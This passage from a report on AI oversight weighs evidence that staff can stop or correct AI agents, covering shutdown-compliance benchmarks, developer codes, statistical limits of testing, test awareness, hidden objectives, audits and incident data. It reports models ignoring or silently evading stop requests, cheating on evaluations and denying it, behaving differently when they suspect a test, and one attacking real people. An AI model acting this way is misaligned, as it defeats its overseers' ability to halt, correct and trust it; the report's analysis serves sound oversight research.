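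The paper offers proofs and suggestions for building the five scores into current models, but no results from a trained agent. Nayebi acknowledges that the proposed measures of truthfulness and irreversible effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and that agents working for hours would need richer data.

### How recent models compare

Thorstad cautions against drawing strong conclusions from tests in which models resisted shutdown, because the most comprehensive study he examined used only one kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance.

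*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) has since compared seven recent models on a wider range of tasks. The researchers inserted a request to stop, worded in six ways, at ten points in each of 150 coding tasks and recorded work sessions, which produced 63,000 responses. The models could check whether the request came from the authorised operator. In smaller tests, the researchers removed this check and also measured how often models obeyed requests from someone without authority.

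The table shows how often each model failed to comply with a genuine request, and how many of 32 unauthorised requests it obeyed.

| Model | Command-line tasks, with check | Real developers' sessions, with check | Command-line tasks, no check | Unauthorised requests obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
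| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Four of the models almost always stopped when the check was available, but results in one setting did not reliably predict results in another. Qwen's failure rate was 0.9% on a third group of tasks, which involved fixing software faults, and 11.7% on command-line tasks. A developer could make its model look much safer by reporting only the 0.9% figure.

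The last two columns show why a regulator should ask about wrongful stops as well as failures to stop. Without a way to check who was asking, Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests to stop but obeyed only one of the unauthorised ones. Gemini ignored few genuine requests but obeyed most of the unauthorised ones, so an outsider could easily have halted its work. A way to verify who sent a request is therefore also a safety mechanism. Biyani and colleagues did not test unauthorised requests with the check in place, so their results do not show how much it would reduce wrongful stops.

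In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they were nearly finished or that the task came first. Kimi treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its behaviour, but these responses suggest that training a model to finish tasks can conflict with training it to stop.

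Many failures were also silent. Without the check, the model carried on without openly refusing or postponing the shutdown in 77% of the non-compliant responses. A company that monitors its agents only for refusals would miss most of these failures.

A failure in this study means that the model did not stop when asked, which is different from sabotaging a shutdown switch. The study does not cover other conditions of corrigibility, such as repairing a broken shutdown button or being honest about mistakes. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, though outside judges found the tests built from real sessions harder to recognise as tests. Several of the developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date.

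Even a low failure rate matters when a model receives many stop requests. If users make 10,000 stop requests a year, a model that fails to comply with 0.3% of them will do so about 30 times.

### What developers promise

Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. The draft requires the company's models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Businesses and users can customise the models in other ways but cannot override this requirement. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model must not hide its reasoning from reviewers and must fail a task if completing it would break the code.

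These rules are strong as written, but Microsoft has not yet trained its current models on them. It opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and plans to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027.

A company's rule that its model should accept correction and shutdown, its training toward that rule, and the model's measured behaviour are different kinds of evidence. The rule shows what the company intends. Training records can show whether the company tried to produce that behaviour, for example by rewarding the model for stopping halfway through a task when asked. Only measurements of the released version show whether the training worked, since even a thoroughly trained model could ignore one stop request in twenty.

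A model might also stop reliably when told to even though its developer never wrote a rule requiring it. That is useful to current customers, but the developer could lose the behaviour in the next update without noticing or breaking any promise. If the rule is written down, the developer can test every new version against it, and a regulator can hold the developer to it.

Microsoft also plans to measure its models' behaviour. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the first version of its method covers 15 behaviours. In one scenario, a system has to stop a file transfer without reversing the steps it has already completed. This is a sensible test, because reversing them would be a further action that nobody had ordered. However, the published examples are synthetic conversations Microsoft generated with one of its models. They could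 show whether a model gives the right answer about a file transfer, but they would be weaker evidence of what an agent does with real files and an unfinished task.

The draft code therefore gives a regulator no reason to credit a current Microsoft model. A regulator could credit a later model if Microsoft showed that it had trained the model on the final code and published results for that version.

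### Assessed correctability

People who stop a model to fix it and use it again also need to know whether corrections will work. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) proposes that developers report this in an "Assessed Correctability" section of the model's documentation, alongside descriptions of its intended use and test results.

The proposal is for agents that can modify how they themselves learn. Such an agent might go on behaving well while becoming harder to correct, even if it never openly resists anyone. The new section would report:

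- how well the agent can adopt a new rule, or unlearn a behaviour, within a fixed budget of examples and computing power;
- how much a fixed set of corrections changes it;
- whether it still represents concepts that matter for safety, such as deception;
- how much learning capacity the developer has protected for future corrections, and by what means;
- whether the mechanism that approves the agent's changes to itself is beyond the agent's reach;
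- logs showing whether the changes it accepted kept it correctable.

The first item could also be useful for ordinary AI systems. For example, if essay-marking software penalises regional spellings, the supplier could retrain it on 200 corrected essays, then test it on 1,000 new ones that contain other regional spellings. If the marks improve only on the original 200, the retraining has not corrected the general fault. A regulator could specify the number of examples and the time allowed, so that suppliers could not keep retraining until they got a good result.

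The experimental evidence for the proposal is thin. Wang and colleagues trained small models on an artificial classification task and found that those trained past a set limit kept almost the same accuracy but benefited about 12% less from later correction. The benefit fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044, a difference much smaller than the reported margins of 0.003 to 0.004. The researchers call this a toy illustration. The result is a reason to measure correctability, but it is not evidence that advanced agents are becoming less correctable.

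The proposed section also lacks a shutdown test. A regulator that adopted the section would need to add one that measures how often the model stops when authorised people tell it to and how often it stops when anyone else tells it to.

### What a regulator may infer

These kinds of evidence answer different questions, and a developer may be tempted to present one as if it were another.

| Evidence | What a regulator may infer | What remains unproved |
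|---|---|---|
| A proof that a design accepts shutdown | Any system that meets the assumptions will accept it | That the product meets them |
| A proof that useful agents have reasons to resist | The developer should explain which assumption its agent breaks | That this model resists |
| A high rate of compliance in tests | This version usually stops in similar settings | That it stops in unfamiliar ones |
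| A failure to stop in a test | The model's cooperation is not enough on its own | How often it fails in ordinary use |
| A written commitment | The developer intends the model to accept shutdown | That training has achieved this |
| A successful correction test | People could correct this fault in this version | That they could correct other faults or later versions |

Failures are more informative to a regulator than successes. One confirmed failure to comply with a genuine correction or shutdown request shows that operators need another way to stop the model, and even a thousand successes would not rule out that need.

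The other way to stop the model should not depend on its cooperation. Suppose a model ignores 4% of stop requests, and the control that cancels its bank key fails 1% of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, both occur in 4 of every 10,000 emergencies. But if the supposedly external control works by sending the model a stop request, it will fail whenever the model ignores that request, or in about 400 of every 10,000 emergencies.

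The failures may be related, though. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system can work around an attempt to interrupt it, so a model that ignores a stop request might also use its access to keep its bank key active. The control therefore has to be somewhere the model cannot reach. Soares and colleagues would not rely on this alone, because a very capable system might find a way past barriers that looked solid to their builders. That is a good reason to want a cooperative model as well, but not a reason to count its cooperation as part of the external control. A company can show that the control does not depend on the model's cooperation by running a drill in which a simple program that ignores every stop request replaces the model, and checking that the control still works.

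## What tests and audits can show about a safety mechanism

A drill that tests an external control on a program that ignores every stop request gives strong evidence of whether the control works. Regulators will often receive weaker evidence, such as a technical file or the developer's own test results, and have to decide how much they can conclude from it.

### Six kinds of evidence

Suppose a wholesaler claims that its staff can stop the AI agent that pays its suppliers. The table ranks the evidence the wholesaler might offer, roughly from weakest to strongest.

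| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's statement | The company has committed itself to the claim | It costs little to make and can be vague |
| Design documents | The mechanism exists on paper, and a reviewer can look for flaws in it | The running system may differ |
| The developer's own tests | The mechanism worked under conditions the developer chose | The developer can choose easy conditions or report only the good results |
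| Tests by outsiders | It worked under conditions somebody else chose | Outsiders may not know where the weak points are |
| Drills on the live system | It works with the real staff, accounts and servers | Drills are few, and staff may expect them |
| Records of operation | Staff used it in real emergencies, with known results | Emergencies are rare, and nobody logs a failure that nobody noticed |

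The order is only a rough guide. Two years of logs don't show whether a stop button works if nobody pressed it, so a careful outside test would be better evidence. Logs are most useful when they record real stops, how long each took and what was still running afterwards.

Records can also expose failures that tests at launch would miss. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the disclosure, links the gap to a worse rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. Design documents could have looked satisfactory throughout that time.

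A model's own account of its actions belongs near the bottom of the table, and a log that the wholesaler's agent writes about itself is closer to such an account than to an independent record. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and found that all five cheated. When researchers asked about the cheating, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

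Developers' tests vary in quality too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can change with details as small as whether a question is multiple-choice. The results of a stop-button test might similarly depend on when testers press the button.

### How many successes a claim needs

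Suppose a stop mechanism fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with *n* successes, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a run of *n* successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

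| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the approximation is poor for so few trials. A few drills can prove little, so even after a year of successful quarterly drills, a company has ruled out only failure rates above 53%.

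The trials must also be independent. The ShutdownMod study, for example, collected 9,000 responses from each model, 60 for each of 150 tasks. If a model had stopped every time, 3/*n* would give an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. But a model that stops at one point in a task will probably stop at the next point too. If responses within a task always succeeded or failed together, the study would have only 150 independent trials, and the bound would be 2%.

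Selective reporting can make a poor mechanism look good. A mechanism that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer runs 20 such series, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. A regulator should therefore ask how many series the developer ran, or require it to register each one in advance. Developers also need to report failures, since even one in 300 trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

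Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure is extremely rare. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of airliners, whose critical systems should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing for long enough to show this would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

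Aircraft engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that without this understanding, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. With strong prior reasons to think the system has no faults, the same *n* hours can justify confidence in roughly another 10*n*. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this understanding infeasible for machine learning and prefer to surround AI with simpler guards that engineers can understand.

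A program that cancels a bank key may be simple enough for this approach, but a language model is not. The same 300 successful trials can therefore justify more confidence that the program will cancel the key than that the model will stop when told to. A guard that itself relies on AI, as many monitors do, loses some of this advantage. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

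### When tests stop resembling use

The 3/*n* bound applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves there as it did in the trials. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under evaluation, can break this assumption. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend).

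In the worst case, a model would always stop when it suspected a test, and only the other 4% of trials would show how it behaves with users. Only 12 of 300 successful trials would then be informative about ordinary use, and the bound would rise from 1% to 22%. The developer would need 7,500 trials to get back to 1%.

The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can suspect a test without acting differently. Anthropic has tried to measure this with tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic acknowledges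 that more frequent suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is, so the direction of its effect matters. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so a regulator might trust such tests to rank models even if it can't trust the exact failure rates.

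Developers should not excuse a failure because the model concluded it was being tested. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. By the same logic, a developer should record a failure if an agent ignores a stop request because it believes nothing is real.

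People can be test-aware too. A duty manager who knows a drill starts at ten o'clock will be at the right screen. Unannounced drills avoid this, though they may disrupt the business. The purely technical part of an external control does not have this problem, because cancelling a bank key works the same way in a drill as in an emergency.

The bound also stops applying when the use or the model changes, for example when a wholesaler that tested its agent on small payments lets it sign contracts. Monitoring can also become less useful as models change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A regulator could require new trials whenever the model, its tools or its tasks change substantially.

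### A safety case for a stop function

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby use the broader term "assurance case". In their description, a main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which rests on evidence or on still smaller claims.

Suppose the wholesaler's main claim is that the agent reaches a safe state within two minutes in at least 99% of cases where an alert calls for a stop. It offers three supporting claims, and every trial succeeded.

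| Supporting claim | Evidence | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| The control cancels every copy's bank key, whatever the model does | 300 trials with a program that ignores stop requests | 1% |
| Stopping leaves no payment half-finished or unrecorded | 60 trials in the middle of a transfer | 4.9% |
| The person on duty uses the control in time | 10 unannounced drills, some at night | 26% |

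The stop works only if all three claims hold, so its failure rate could be as high as the sum of the bounds, about 32%. The wholesaler has never seen a failure, but its evidence supports a success rate of only about 68%, far short of 99%. Even 68% slightly overstates the evidence, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three are right could be as low as 85%.

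More technical trials would barely help because the duty manager is the weak point. Running 300 unannounced drills at one a week would take nearly six years. The wholesaler could instead make a weaker safety claim, or have software pause payments automatically, which it could test thousands of times. Without the safety case, a regulator might have seen 370 successes in 370 trials and missed this weakness.

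The argument also assumes that the wholesaler knows about every running copy and that the bank key is the agent's only way to move money. A reviewer should try to disprove both assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge an assurance case because a tidy hierarchy of claims can make weak evidence look convincing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) contains eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An outsider can therefore dispute one claim without rebutting the whole 186-page report. Anthropic also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately and acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

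### Claims about hidden objectives

Some claims about a system are much harder to test than whether it stops. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for bounded claims, such as a limit on a particular kind of error. But it argues that they cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one throughout testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

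Successful shutdown tests are evidence against a hidden aim of avoiding shutdown only if a model with that aim would sometimes fail them. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an aim. If a model with that aim would stop in every test, the estimate stays at 10% even after 30,000 successful stops. If it would fail to stop in 1% of tests, 300 successful stops in a row lower the estimate to about 0.5%. A clean record doesn't show how well a model could hide the aim, so the regulator can't tell from the record alone which estimate is right.

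Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from the results to the claim. Such a claim may still be true. How much an outsider can check depends partly on access, which they divide into five levels adapted from earlier work by Casper and colleagues.

| Level of access | What the verifier can examine |
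|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's responses to queries |
| Outside-the-box | Responses and supporting documents |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal activity, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure environment |
| White-box | The full weights, training data and training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a state body can examine under its legal powers |

These levels describe access to a model. To assess an external stop mechanism, a regulator also needs access to the operator's accounts, servers and staff, because even complete access to the weights would not show whether the manager on duty at night can find the stop control.

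Seth and Sankarapu then coded 21 laws, standards and other frameworks. For each, they compared the access its evidence seems to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get. They rated 16 amber, meaning special access arrangements could close the gap, at least in part. They rated three red, meaning outsiders do not currently have the necessary access at scale. These were the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, was partly green because most of its claims suit behavioural tests. A United Nations resolution received no rating.

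The coding is closer to informed opinion than to measurement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also mention four red entries where their table has three, and say SB 53 lacks civil penalties, although it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The argument about hidden objectives does not depend on the count, so these mistakes do not affect it.

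Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of something such as deception. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% would raise 1,094 flags per 100,000 responses, and only 95 would be correct.

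They propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier would try to reproduce three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that changes parts of the model to see which ones a behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The verifier would publish the result even if it could not reproduce the evidence. They think that the probes and smaller experiments are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet practical for the largest models.

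Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. One is that better behavioural tests and safety cases should be enough, as in aviation and medicine. They reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what these products can do. Another objection is that evaluators simply need more access. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the access developers now grant produces mostly behavioural evidence. Other critics consider research on models' internals too immature, and the two respond that the pilot they propose would be voluntary.

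The objection they take most seriously is that probes might create a new kind of fragile assurance, since a probe can give repeatable results without detecting what matters. They respond by looking for agreement among the three kinds of evidence. If the pilot failed, they would want governments to narrow the claims that developers must support.

The remaining objection bears most directly on stop mechanisms. AI control researchers design safeguards that limit harm whatever the model's objectives are, so they don't have to prove that a hidden objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu reply that some laws concern the model itself, which is a different question. This is fair, but a regulator deciding how much credit to give a control over a bank key can ask whether staff can cut off the money if the model resists. That is a bounded question that people can answer by testing.

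Both researchers work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company. Companies that build tools for examining models would benefit if regulators asked for this kind of evidence. That is a reason to scrutinise the proposed remedy, though the problem of identical test records exists regardless of who raises it.

### Who checks under the law

The AI Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity. Under Article 43, they will review their quality management system, technical file and development process, then sign a declaration that the system conforms. The provider of software that ranks ambulance calls, for instance, could put it on the market without any outsider having seen its stop function work. A regulator can investigate later, but by then the system may already be in use.

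Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority. Biometric systems need this assessment unless the provider fully applies the official standards or specifications. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. A notified body assessing a biometric system can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and can examine the trained model and its parameters if it has exhausted other means of checking. The law therefore allows deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, at least for this small group of systems.

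The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays for the assessment, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient. Public authorities designate and supervise notified bodies, which partly offsets this incentive. A certificate for an Annex III system can last up to four years, though a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Many changes during that period may not be classed as substantial, such as a change in the number of staff who know how to use the stop button.

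The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on outside testing. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, test results and safeguards. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, or the developer searches early enough and still cannot find a suitable evaluator. The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator could matter, because there are few such organisations, and Seth and Sankarapu note that those they list are largely British and American. The evaluators would be testing the model, so their results would not show whether a wholesaler that uses it can cut off its own agent.

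Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer that promised one drill a year can pass by holding one. They could object that one drill proves almost nothing only if they also judged the framework itself. Annual audits may also lag behind the technology, since Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months in 2026.

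### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic already voluntarily lets outsiders review its safety claims. On 20 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous rating.

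Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

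The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

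A regulator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic might credit the safeguards, even though the agreement rested mostly on something else. Success in containing a weak model is little evidence that a safeguard would contain a stronger one. If low capability is the main reason for low risk, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and regulators need separate evidence that the safeguards work.

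METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May about another part of Anthropic's previous report, on the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but found the report's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. Such an error can matter in a small survey, and Anthropic's own staff had either missed it or left it uncorrected.

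METR's access has varied between reviews. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read internal documents and interviewed employees. For its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had answers to more than two dozen questions. For the October review, it had only the report. Access depended on agreements with the company because no law set a minimum.

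Reviewers with fuller access can reach different findings. Four METR researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for a project on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Comparing the November and October reviews does not give a precise measure of the effect of access, because they covered different sections of the report, but a reviewer with only the published text could hardly have found the understatement.

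Other people still cannot fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make checking harder, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Under Seth and Sankarapu's definition, METR's findings about the acceleration are therefore partly fragile. METR could at least disclose whether the redactions had affected its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar disclosure.

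### Independence and inside knowledge

METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but the companies give it free access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes other ties. One co-author of the acceleration report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR says it would now require a person in that situation to step aside. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

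Dependence on access may be the larger problem. Reviewers who want a company to invite them back have a reason to soften their criticism, even if they aren't paid. METR's criticisms suggest that it has resisted this pressure, and Anthropic let it publish them. But when a company can veto a review, the public can't judge from published reviews how much criticism the company tolerates, because any it blocked would be missing.

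The developer's engineers know things that an independent auditor may take months to learn, such as which servers they added last week, which alerts staff routinely ignore and which drill nearly went wrong. Without that knowledge, an auditor may spend a week testing the company's best-built control. Even insiders can lose track, as OpenAI did when it overlooked a version of a model it thought it had shut down. An outsider working from a list the company supplies could easily miss the same copy.

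Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access to its premises and researchers, and has compared the arrangement to bank examination. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomes the step but argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but his point about workload is reasonable, because even with access to everything, six people would have to choose what to read.

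A regulator can use the developer's knowledge without letting the developer choose the test. The developer would list every mechanism, its known weaknesses and past failures, and would face a penalty for leaving something out. The auditor would choose the trials, the pass mark and the date, and would decide what to publish. The developer could ask to redact details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but it could not veto the findings. The auditor would disclose any redaction that affected the findings. A law could also guarantee the auditor's access, so that the developer could not refuse further visits after a critical report.

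For the wholesaler, this could be modest. It would give the auditor a list of its running agents and disclose that the night shift has never practised stopping one. The auditor would check the list against the cloud bill for missing agents, then pick an agent and arrive unannounced at three in the morning to see whether the night shift can stop it.

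## Safety mechanisms that exist but are not used

A successful drill shows that staff can stop a system, but not that they will when a real fault appears. Alongside his survey of laws, Perez studied incidents in which AI systems were causing harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them.

### Perez's study of AI incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400, using a summary and up to eight reports for each incident. Perez then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

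The models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and gave each incident one of four grades:

- A stop was available, and somebody used it.
- A stop was available, but nobody used it.
- A stop was possible but absent, because either the technology or the legal authority was missing.
- No stop was feasible, even in principle.

A stop counts as available if somebody could have activated it with a switch or a legal power. No incident received the last grade.

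| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 | 28% |
| No stop, because legal authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
| No stop, because technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

One example of missing technology is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky. No system then existed that could have detected the danger in time. The main example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts kept using it for years despite evidence that it was inaccurate and racially biased. It would have been easy to switch off, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it.

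If the coding is right, the technical means to stop the system existed in 846 of the 972 incidents in which it was not stopped. In 340 of those 846, a stop was available, and in the other 506, only the authority to use it was missing. A regulator who asked only whether the system could be switched off would have heard "yes" in most of the 972 incidents.

When a system was stopped, an institution usually made the decision. Companies withdrew 76 systems themselves, agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 stops. Built-in stops may still work well, since one that prevents harm may also keep the incident out of the database.

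The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agents. The table breaks down the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, first by type of harm and then by how independently the system acted.

| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
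| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

These results suggest different questions for different products. A regulator might start by asking who can order tenant-scoring software to be switched off. For a delivery robot, the regulator would need to check that it can detect a child and stop in time.

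The figures are weak evidence about software agents, though, such as one that pays invoices. Of the 30 agents that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. Agents were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of agents or because agents are more dangerous.

### Limits of the figures

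The 80% figure is not an estimate for AI failures in general, because the database depends on public reports and journalists are less likely to write about a stop that prevented harm. Perez also does not count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is over. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as having no stop. When the harm lasts only a second, the absence of a stop is not evidence of carelessness.

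The number of unused stops is also uncertain. If a company could have switched off its own chatbot but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might call that stop available, while another might call it absent because nobody could require the company to use it. The models' classifications differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez classed the stop as available but unused when no other rule settled the matter, so the figure of 340 may well be too high.

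The number of legal gaps depends heavily on one convention. The models had to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video), as a gap in legal authority, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. The gap could also be called technical, since no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were reclassified as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Technology would still be the main gap for agents and physical harm, but those incidents would differ much less from the others.

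Perez also settled many of the hard cases himself. The two models' feasibility codings matched only about 60% of the time, and he resolved their disagreements about agents and physical harm. He also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the codings matched, and changed five. To avoid favouring his own argument, he registered his rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole set, and the rules generally resolved doubtful cases against it. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without his intervention, the system was not stopped in 83%. The finding that people rarely stopped these systems is therefore much better supported than the division between legal and technical gaps.

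### Authority and cost

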